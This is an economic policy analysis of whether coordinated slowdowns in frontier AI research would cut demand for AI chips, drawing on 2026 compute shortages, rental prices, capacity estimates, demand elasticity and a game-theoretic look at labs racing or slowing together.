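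Such a deep cut is needed partly because capability rises slowly with computing power. According to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability multiplies the computing power required. If one step takes ten times as much, a lab that cuts its research computing by 70% loses only about half a step. Efficiency gains weaken a cap further. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at METR, speaking personally, says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from getting more out of each chip. Regulators who wanted a given slowdown might therefore have to keep tightening the cap, which would free more chips each time.

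The effect of a cap on demand for chips depends on how the cap is written. If it limits the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capability research, that research can grow whenever the lab grows. Under a 15% cap, a lab with 100 units of computing power that now uses 64 for capability research could use only 15. To get back to 64, it would need about 427 units in total and a profitable use for the other 363. A lab determined to keep up would then have a reason to buy more chips than it had planned.

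*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard limit on the total computing power a company may use for research and development. Below the limit, the company would pay a tax that rose with its use. A separate limit on single training runs would make evasion harder. Once a company had reached the total limit, buying more chips would not let it do more research, though it could still buy as many as its customers would pay for.

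The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, falls somewhere in between. It would have the government set minimum allocations of computing power and adjust them as it measures how capable models have become. Another option is a cap on the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research. This works much more like a waiting period, since labs could keep all their research chips and would only have to use weaker assistants.

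### Treaties, chips and data centres

Lifland's group wants to go further than a cap, by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international deal. One of the two model agreements it points to, Plan S, is a November 2025 draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under Plan S, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

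The draft agreement would directly cut the computing power used for frontier training, and a lab could not escape the limits by moving to a rival country that had signed. But the draft preserves access to current AI applications, so the computing power used to run them for users could keep growing. Total demand would fall at first if research use shrank faster than this use grew. Over several years, demand would depend on how much more people wanted to use models that were no longer improving much.

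The other agreement, the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, allows enormous growth in hardware, so a chipmaker could do extremely well under it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that total computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040, nearly doubling every year even in the later period. Companies could keep researching new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

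Forethought sees that growth as a danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run about 25 times faster than it would today, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. A year of progress in an explosion today might take a couple of weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040. Anyone who accepts these numbers has a strong reason to want a treaty that limits the number of chips as well as what their owners may do with them. Such a treaty would almost necessarily reduce chip sales.

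American policy specialists propose reallocation much more often. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether pacing is worth its drawbacks. If it becomes necessary, they want to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They would also try not to slow the adoption of today's models, and to speed it up if possible. Broad bans on new data centres would cut chip purchases far more directly, but Fist and colleagues mention them as an example of the badly reasoned policy that a public backlash might produce.

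## Who would use the computing power that is freed

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, most of the chips freed from capability research go to serving customers. That could happen at a real lab only if people want much more AI than they can get now. If they do, labs can cut research and still use as many chips as before, and the third premise fails. A lab's own customers are most likely to use the freed chips, because the lab can serve them on the same chips without signing a contract or constructing a building.

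### Rationing in 2026

In the spring the labs had too few chips to serve their existing customers. In March Anthropic began throttling its tools at busy times, and in April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) was up 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, while the usual cloud standard of 99.99% allows about 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept failing.

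OpenAI was short of computing power too. In March it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free capacity for coding and business products. Traffic through its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, a pace of roughly sevenfold a year. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying the company was making "some very tough trades" about what to drop. On 20 April GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant. The shortage continued into September, when OpenAI was still turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan.

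Some of this demand exists because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Extra use costs them nothing until they hit a limit, and many would want less if they paid by the token. OpenAI switched business users of its coding agent, Codex, to token-based charges in early April, which should make future queues a better guide to demand.

### Why agents use so much more than chat

A chatbot can answer most questions with one call to the model. An agent works in a loop. It reads a file, changes something, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, and each step is another call. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per task. Each call also has to take account of the earlier steps, so the amount of text the model processes keeps growing.

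If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 at every step and makes 50 calls, the model processes 2.95 million input tokens in total. A chatbot question with 3,000 tokens of text needs about a thousandth of that.

Labs avoid most of the rereading by keeping the model's intermediate calculations in memory, which engineers call caching. In the example, the model then processes only the 108,000 new tokens, under 4% of the total. But the stored material takes up memory that could hold other users' work, and the chip has to read all of it again for every token the model writes. Even with caching, agents use a lot of computing power. Westenberg (2026) estimates in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that one request to an agent can use more computing power than hundreds of chatbot requests did in 2023.

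### Epoch AI's estimates of capacity

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It imagined that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, served a single model, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

A chip answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole request, at a speed limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed limited by how fast it can read from memory. Epoch AI calculated the time for each stage, allowing the stages to overlap as they do in real systems. It then corrected the result against 111 actual tests, because the uncorrected calculation overestimated speed by a factor of five on average.

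With requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000-token requests, typical of coding agents, they could generate 6 billion. With 128,000-token requests, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many as with 8,000-token requests.

Epoch AI had to estimate demand from proxies. By one estimate, providers process about 5 billion tokens a second in total, most of them input. If the ratio of input to output is 8 to 1, as in the shortest requests, the chips would have to write about 0.6 billion tokens a second, but they could write 20 billion. This suggests that the world had plenty of chips for ordinary use at the end of 2025.

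Epoch AI estimated how many tokens coding agents would have to process if the roughly 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The total is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For the longest requests, that is about 0.4 to 8 times what the chips could supply.

Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely near, since demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. If both trends held, even the low estimate of demand would exceed capacity for the longest requests within about ten months. The figures support a shortage of capacity for agents much better than a general shortage. They also contain errors in opposite directions. Epoch AI overstated supply by assuming that none of these chips were doing research, and it overstated the computing power that agents need by assuming that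 nothing was cached.

A second estimate, published in November, deals with the caching problem. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured how many agents the world's chips could serve at once if each request had 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains the index in Russian. Capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while raw arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

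So supply has been growing faster than the May study suggested. A sevenfold annual rise in demand, OpenAI's pace over the winter, would exceed that growth, but a fourfold rise would not. Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next platform is about a 2.2-fold improvement per chip on the GB300, whereas the GB300 was an eightfold improvement on the older H200. The index measures potential throughput, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated amount.

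### Rental prices since the spring

Rents are a more direct sign of shortage than any of these estimates. The hourly rent for a Blackwell chip rose 48% in the two months to early April, from $2.75 to $4.08. The rent for an H200 jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then began to rise again, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

Rental prices for AI chips kept rising after the September talk of slowing down. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its list prices by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, 2026). Later that month the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the increases since January (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). The table lists them beside the late November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as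 B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Nvidia chip | Change in rent, January to October 2026 | Rent per hour, 28 November | Change over the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | +160% | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | +120% | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | No figure | $10.85 | −5.7% |

These prices come from different indexes, and the level depends a lot on the method. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The direction of prices is clearer than their exact level. Chips normally lose value as they age, but the H100, which went on sale in 2022, costs more to rent than it did in January.

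High rents don't show who is bidding for chips, though. Labs rent them for research as well as to serve customers, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If research did much to push rents up, cutting it would bring them down, and today's rents would overstate demand from other users.

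### What cheaper computing power does to demand

Falling rents would bring in more users. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which offsets some of the saving and can offset all of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

Whether greater efficiency raises total chip use depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new model needs half the chip time for each task and the lab halves its price. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers run about 2.8 times as many tasks, and total chip time rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they run only 1.4 times as many, and chip time falls by 29%. Chip time stays the same at an elasticity of one and rises only above that.

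A cut in research is slightly different, because each task still takes as much chip time as before and only the rent falls. Elasticity then determines how far rents must drop before other users take all the freed chips. If research uses 20% of the whole market's computing power and is cut by two-thirds, other uses have to grow by 17% to fill the gap. Rents would need to fall by about 14% with an elasticity of one, and by about 27% with an elasticity of 0.5. Even the larger fall would leave the B200 far more expensive to rent than it was in January.

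Someone would use the freed chips either way, but their owners would be as well off as before only if enough customers were waiting to rent the chips at today's prices.

The evidence fits a price elasticity of demand for AI well above one, but doesn't establish it. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and token use has since grown roughly tenfold a year. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) that more efficient models are not reducing the need for computing power, because demand depends on "how many bots we decide to spin". But models were also getting much better over those years, and it is hard to separate customers who came for the lower price from those who came for the new abilities. In a slowdown,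 the second group would grow more slowly.

Safety work would take some of the freed chips, though probably a minority. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, it takes 14 of the 45 percentage points that capability research gives up. Monitoring as thorough as OpenAI's would use more chips if labs extended it from research to everything they serve to users. Testing agents also takes a lot of computing power, because a tester has to run the agent through long tasks many times. But a lab that does less research would need less computing power to monitor it.

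### Signs of spare capacity

By June 2026, prices for some computing power were falling, and companies had begun to watch their bills. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and now limits what employees spend. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that some companies need a "workhorse", not a "supercar". In the same article, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that demand still exceeded supply by at least five times and perhaps ten. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the falling prices, because owners have little reason to charge less when demand so far exceeds supply.

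Customers who want a model for everyday work can save a lot. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares models that anyone can download with closed ones of similar ability and finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost. Part of that saving comes from avoiding the closed lab's profit margin, so chip time per task probably falls by less than four-fifths. Ornn argues that open models keep older chips in use. Ornn has a stake in the market, since it finds renters for spare chips and hopes to see futures contracts based on its rental index.

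Meta said it would sell its excess computing capacity. The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’* notes that investors could take this as a clever way to earn money or as an admission that Meta had bought more than it needs. Either way, Meta's spare chips would compete for the same renters as any chips a lab gave up.

The closest test of the third premise came in late November. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips and that SpaceX was looking for another customer to rent them. SpaceX was offering the chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, against a market price of $6.53. It had also cut its rental price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

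The Blackwell cut is less alarming than it sounds because the old rents were far above the late November prices in the table, and the new ones are close to them. New Street Research similarly argues in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) that SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the rates that large ones already paid. The H200 offer is more worrying, since it is 23% below the market. Even so, 50,000 chips at $5 an hour come to about $2.2 billion a year, or some 5% of what Anthropic now spends on computing. Musk disputes that Anthropic is leaving and says it may want 10 gigawatts more, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). None of these accounts links the decision to pacing. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, so it may be swapping old chips for new ones.

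The same renters may also get more capacity from elsewhere. In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) argues that American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia could free some of those chips for American labs in the short term, just as a lot of other computing power comes up for rent. Two investors told Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* that they had turned down deals in computing-power trading because they doubted that the shortage would last. But Dylan Patel and Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, interviewed by Kantrowitz in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, argue that demand continues to outrun supply. Their case depends on AI spreading from coding into fields such as chip design and drug discovery, which a long slowdown might delay.

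### Whether research chips suit customers

Freed chips may also be the wrong kind. According to the November index, one H200 can serve only an eighth as many agents as a GB300, so a lab that moved 100,000 H200s from research to agents would gain the capacity of 12,500 GB300s. SemiAnalysis describes serving agents as a problem for the whole system, because the machines have to pass stored context to one another and move some of it to slower memory when the chips' own memory fills up. Agents also need more ordinary processors. Morgan Stanley estimates that they need one for every AI chip, while chatbots need one for every twelve. A site built for one very large training run may have too few of these processors, and its owner will have paid for fast site-wide links that customers' requests rarely need.

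Rents suggest that the penalty is smaller than eightfold. In late November an H200 cost 63% as much to rent as a B300, the chip inside GB300 systems. Renters would not pay that much for an eighth of the usefulness, so they must be using H200s for other things, such as shorter requests, smaller models or training. But some of those renters are doing research, and they would not rent the freed chips if everyone cut research at once.

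### How much unmet demand it would take

At the start of a slowdown, the third premise fails if other users want enough extra computing power, at today's prices and on the kind of chips available, to fill the gap. For the whole market, the amount needed is the 17% used above. A lab that puts 60% of its chips into research would need its other uses to double, so it would probably have to let some chips go to other companies. The steps labs have taken so far free much less computing power than this, and almost any queue of waiting users would absorb it.

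The queue also has to last, because new chips keep arriving. Let g be the growth that other uses need to fill the gap, S the factor by which serving capacity grows each year, and D the factor by which other users' demand grows. For the shortage to cover the gap for t years, those users must start out wanting at least

(1 + g) × (S / D)^t

times what they get now. If demand grows as fast as capacity, the fraction S/D is one and a queue of 17% lasts indefinitely. If demand grows more slowly, the queue drains. The table uses the 17% case and capacity growth of 3.4-fold a year.

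| What other users want, compared with what they get | How long the queue lasts if demand triples each year | How long it lasts if demand doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 7 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 times | 2 years | 6 months |
| 2 times | Over 4 years | 1 year |
| 5 times | Over 10 years | Under 3 years |

Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. If demand only doubled each year, other users would have to want about twice the computing power they get at the start for the queue to last one year, and 3.4 times for it to last two. The shortage Singh estimates would be more than enough, if the estimate is right and the shortage falls evenly on all users. Epoch AI's estimates for coding agents range from no shortage to a very large one. The rise in rents suggests that a queue existed in November but doesn't show how long it was.

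The extra demand needed from other users will also grow if the labs take a larger share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years. If that raised research from 20% of all computing power to 40%, other users would immediately have to want 44% more computing power to make up for a two-thirds cut in research use.

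## How slower progress could hold back the growth of demand

How long demand from waiting customers could make up for a cut in research depends on how fast that demand grows, which depends on why it grows. The strongest argument for the September inference is the fourth premise, that demand grows because models get better. If that is true, a lab that slows down frees some chips now and also delays the new abilities that would have created demand for chips later.

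### Why better models lead to more use

The link between progress and demand is easiest to see with agents. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It finishes a 20-step job about 67% of the time but a 100-step job only 13% of the time, so hardly anyone would give it the 100-step job. At 99.5% a step, it finishes that job 61% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so they would do better than this, but a small gain in reliability can still make much longer jobs worth handing over.

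Longer jobs also use disproportionately more computing power. Without caching, the coding agent described earlier would process 580,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 10.9 million over 100, which is 19 times as many tokens for five times as many steps.

Invesco names two drivers of demand, better models and wider adoption. In its account, better models add to demand in two ways: labs use computing power before a release, and customers use more of it when a model reasons in many steps. A real slowdown would reduce the labs' use and hold back the customers' extra use. Invesco also thinks that each driver reinforces the other, which makes them hard to separate and means that a slowdown would weaken adoption too.

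Companies are already building for uses that don't exist yet. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that the AI industry must be worth $6 trillion within a few years to pay for its investment, with $4 trillion of that from entirely new applications and services. The research firm Gartner calculates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover the spending they have announced, their financing costs and a 12% return, but it forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. Gartner presumably expects models to keep improving, in which case slower progress would widen the gap.

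Customers can also cut their spending faster than labs can. Labs book much of their computing power years before they know how much customers will use, but many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can spend less at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue.

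### How sales respond to new releases

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. This shows that customers move to new models quickly, but not how much extra they buy. A lab that replaced its models every few months would get a high share of its revenue from new ones even if its customers never bought any more.

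Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. The half-year total implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so quarterly growth fell from roughly 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Seasonal habits may also have contributed. The percentages make the change look bigger than it was, since Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

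This episode suggests that a model's quality affects a lab's sales, but it is weak evidence about total demand, because customers who preferred Astra took their work to OpenAI, which also needs chips. Customers often change favourites; Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found frequent turnover among the leading models. If all the labs slowed together, none would lose customers to a better rival, though customers might start less new work.

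The same study offers better support for the fourth premise. Its preliminary estimates of the short-run price elasticity of demand are just above one, so price cuts alone should raise spending very little. With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise use about 12.6-fold but spending by only 26%. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold in a year. Some of that growth came from taking market share from rivals, but lower prices probably explain only a small part of the rest.

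Better models are the obvious alternative explanation, but not the only one. Companies may need a year or more to reorganise their work around a cheaper model, and a short-run elasticity would not include the demand that follows. People also learn what existing models can do. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 with the company a year earlier now spend about $900, including those who cut back or left. Models also improved and agents spread over that year, so this figure can't be used to separate the effect of better models from that of customers adapting to existing ones.

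Much of the work people give to AI doesn't need the best model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Users of open models would hardly notice a short slowdown at the frontier, because those models could keep improving until they caught up.

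### Luria's prediction and Amazon's warehouses

Luria thinks a real slowdown would hurt sellers such as Nvidia and CoreWeave far more than the hyperscalers that buy from them, and share prices on 14 September moved roughly in line with that view. He cites Amazon's pullback from warehouses after the pandemic as a precedent for hyperscalers pausing to absorb what they have built.

Amazon did cut back. It announced in early 2022 that it would slow its property expansion and sublet more space, according to CoStar's *Amazon's streamlined warehouse network drives lower shipping costs, higher profit*. The company's finance chief said that lower spending on warehouses and transport was the main reason capital expenditure fell by more than $10 billion in 2023. Amazon published these results for the two years:

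| Amazon, billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 46.8 | 84.9 | +38.2 |
| Purchases of property and equipment, after sales and incentives | 58.3 | 48.1 | −10.2 |
| Free cash flow (the first row minus the second) | −11.6 | 36.8 | +48.4 |

Luria is right that Amazon's cash flow surged while building fell and sales grew 12%. But building less accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest came from operations, especially North American retail, which went from a loss of $2.8 billion to a profit of $14.9 billion. Amazon credited a regional delivery network that made orders cheaper to fulfil, and it also cut more than 25,000 jobs over two years. Using its existing warehouses more fully probably helped, but the accounts don't show by how much.

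The comparison may understate how tempting a pause would be now. In 2022 Amazon's purchases came to about 125% of its cash from operations. In the year to September 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Amazon's October earnings call, operations produced $168.3 billion and free cash flow was −$42.4 billion. Purchases were therefore about $211 billion, again about 125% of cash from operations. Halving them would free about $105 billion a year, more than twice the whole recovery of 2023, even if operations did not improve.

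For now Amazon's cloud business has little excess capacity to absorb. Its sales rose 39% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes chief executive Andy Jassy saying of new capacity that "customers are gobbling it up". This doesn't refute Luria, who was describing what would happen if progress slowed.

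The warehouse pause was also short. Amazon's purchases rose by $50.7 billion in 2025, mostly for AI, which cut its free cash flow to $11.2 billion from $38.2 billion in 2024, according to its annual results. In the spring of 2025 Microsoft dropped planned data centres in Ohio, and Wells Fargo analysts reported that Amazon was reconsidering some of its own. NBC Los Angeles' *AI data center boom isn't going bust* describes a report by the bank UBS, which found that a lull in demand was the least supported of several explanations for the cancellations. UBS thought Microsoft had probably signed up for too much space and was dropping the weaker projects. In the third quarter of 2026 American developers started 28% less data centre capacity than in the record spring, but October was the second-biggest month on record, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First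 Time* (2026).

Even a one-year pause that a hyperscaler's customers never noticed would cost its chip suppliers a year of sales to it.

### Spending to avoid falling behind

Some spending on computing power works like insurance. Suppose a hyperscaler sees a 10% chance that a rival with more computing power will take business worth $1 trillion from it. Removing that risk would be worth up to $100 billion, even if the extra chips earned nothing. If a slowdown cut the chance to 5%, the same protection would be worth at most $50 billion.

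The companies rarely describe their spending as insurance, but Jassy told investors in October that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing. Meta planned to spend well over half of its 2026 revenue on capital investment as it tried to be first to superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders in May that the company could sell computing capacity if it found it had overbuilt.

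This motive could also make a pullback spread. Microsoft has more to fear from being short of chips when Google orders more of them, and less when Google orders fewer. But a pullback would spread this way only if rivals slowed together. Luria told Roytburg that either everybody races ahead or everybody agrees to slow.

Even a coordinated slowdown would remove only part of hyperscalers' motive for keeping spare capacity. They also keep it to avoid turning away paying customers, and would still want it for that reason if models stopped improving.

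### Uses that customers have not adopted yet

People who reject the inference reply that customers are far from using everything present models can do. Andrew Batson, head of data centre research at the property firm JLL, told Olick, in *Potential AI slowdown is not end of the world*, that only one in four Americans uses AI every day, so demand for data centres can grow even if new models come slowly. Batson has an interest in that demand growing, because JLL sells services to data centre owners. Barclays analysts estimate that businesses spend just 5% of their IT budgets on AI. Barclays treated this as bad news, because the boom has yet to reach ordinary companies, but it also means there is a lot of room to grow.

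If every American became a daily user, instead of one in four, the number of American daily users would quadruple. World serving capacity, growing 3.4-fold a year, would match that increase in about 14 months. The rest of the world could add more users. But for demand to keep up with capacity for long, each user would have to use much more computing power, which in practice means longer jobs for agents. Some of that growth needs only time and training. At Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several makers, total token volume rose nearly seventeenfold in a year, according to Wallstreetcn, and the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much. Companies that had just started using agents probably accounted for much of that growth.

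Digital Realty's chief executive, Andrew Power, told Olick that demand for ordinary cloud computing had been "stifled" because hyperscalers had to choose between it and the AI labs. That unmet demand may protect his company, which rents out data centres, but it would help AI chipmakers much less because ordinary cloud work mostly runs on other processors.

Invesco expected the September worry to pass, as earlier scares over DeepSeek and Kimi K3 had. It thought that today's models were enough to benefit the economy and that any pause might be "just a multi-week story". That estimate was too short, since Anthropic announced its training delay eleven weeks later, but Invesco's underlying argument doesn't depend on the timing. Invesco said it would change its mind if the growth rate of demand for computing power faltered. It also warned that a lasting slowdown could leave the industry with too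 much supply and cut the investment boom short.

Leung makes the strongest financial argument for the other side. In *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026), he says that if adoption keeps growing, a slightly slower arrival of new abilities "actually helps the shift from spending money to build things" to earning money from what companies have built. That would help the owners of data centres, but for Nvidia it is close to Luria's prediction, because a shift away from building means fewer orders. Leung's argument protects chipmakers only if the owners then reinvest their profits in more chips.

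### Chips and models that last longer

Companies might reinvest if slower progress made chips a safer purchase. A company that expects a chip to earn money for six years instead of four can spread its price over more years and is less likely to own obsolete equipment. But it also replaces the chip less often, which could hold back demand.

Chips that last longer need replacing less often, but they also make computing cheaper, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose an owner keeps 100 chips that each last four years, and so buys 25 a year. If the chips last six years, the owner needs only about 17 a year. But the yearly cost of each chip also falls by a third, and if the owner passes on the saving, customers will use more computing. If the price elasticity of demand is one, the fleet grows to 150 chips and the owner still buys 25 a year. If a chip's life grows by a factor of k and the elasticity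 is e, yearly purchases change by a factor of k^(e − 1). In this example, an elasticity of 1.1 gives a 4% rise and an elasticity of 0.5 gives an 18% fall. Electricity costs don't fall when chips last longer, so purchases would be somewhat lower than these figures.

If Demirer and colleagues' estimate applies to chips, the effect on purchases would be small. But the estimate is for the price of using models over a short period, so it may not apply. Slower progress in models also might not make chips last longer, because Nvidia would still bring out better ones.

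Models are more likely to stay competitive for longer when progress slows. Anthropic now has about six months to earn most of a model's revenue. If a model stayed competitive for a year at the same monthly sales, each training run would bring in twice as much. The lab could then afford larger runs, or earn the same revenue from half as many.

### When each argument applies

The argument from adoption fits 2027 best, and the argument from model quality gets stronger from 2028. The speed of this shift depends on how much further demand could grow without better models. If it could grow by a total factor of R while capacity grows by a factor of S each year, demand could keep up with capacity for ln(R) / ln(S) years.

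| How much demand could still grow with present abilities | Years until capacity catches up if it doubles each year | Years if it grows 3.4-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 30 times | 4.9 | 2.8 |

Counting from December 2026, growth in the fourfold row ends between early and late 2028, while growth in the thirtyfold row lasts until at least 2029. Nobody has measured R, but the fourfold case is roughly what Batson's figure for daily users would allow if each person's use stayed the same. A queue of unserved customers would let growth continue a little longer.

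Most of the forecast growth in spending also comes early. Realtid's *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta* (2026) reported in July, before the talk of pacing, that UBS expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to rise by 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. Spending would have to fall 20% short of that forecast to stop growing in 2027, but only about 6% short to stop growing in 2028.

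Pacing would only slow the improvement of models, so it would mostly delay demand rather than eliminate it. Suppose adoption alone would double demand every year and better models would add another 50%, making it triple. If models improved at half speed for two years, demand would grow sixfold instead of ninefold and end a third below the forecast. If instead better models doubled demand each year and adoption added 50%, the same slowdown would leave demand at half the forecast. In both cases customers would use several times as much computing power as today, but a company that had built for the ninefold rise would have far too much capacity.

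## Why it is hard to slow down alone, and what acting together would take

In most of the examples so far, the labs slowed down together. A lab that slows alone takes a bigger risk, because its customers can buy a better model from a rival while it waits. This makes labs less likely to act on what they have said, and rivals more likely to fill the gap if one lab does. The September inference holds only if labs slow down and rivals don't fill the gap.

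### Two labs and two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to slow or race, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

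If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A always gets one point more by racing, and so does B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would slow.

If a reckless winner might lose control of its own system and endanger its rivals as well as itself, winning the race is worth less and slowing down together is worth more.

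| Trust dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to slow if B slows, earning 4 points instead of 3, but still does best to race if B races. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each lab expects the other to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, A expects 4p + (1 − p) points from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing is better when p is above one half. If slowing alone were worth 1.5 points instead of 1, A would slow whenever p was above one third.

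In both games, chipmakers sell what they planned if both labs race. If only A slows, B gains some of A's customers and has a reason to rent the chips A gives up, so total demand for computing hardly changes and B pays for a larger share of it. Research computing falls with no rival to take it over only if both slow, and total demand then depends on how much of the freed computing customers and safety researchers want.

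Labs also face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab slows until the other cheats and then races forever. Cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while slowing earns 3 every time. Slowing does at least as well as cheating if a lab values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if labs can detect cheating and there are later rounds. If the winner of one round could pull permanently ahead through recursive self-improvement, the prospect of later rounds would do little to discourage cheating.

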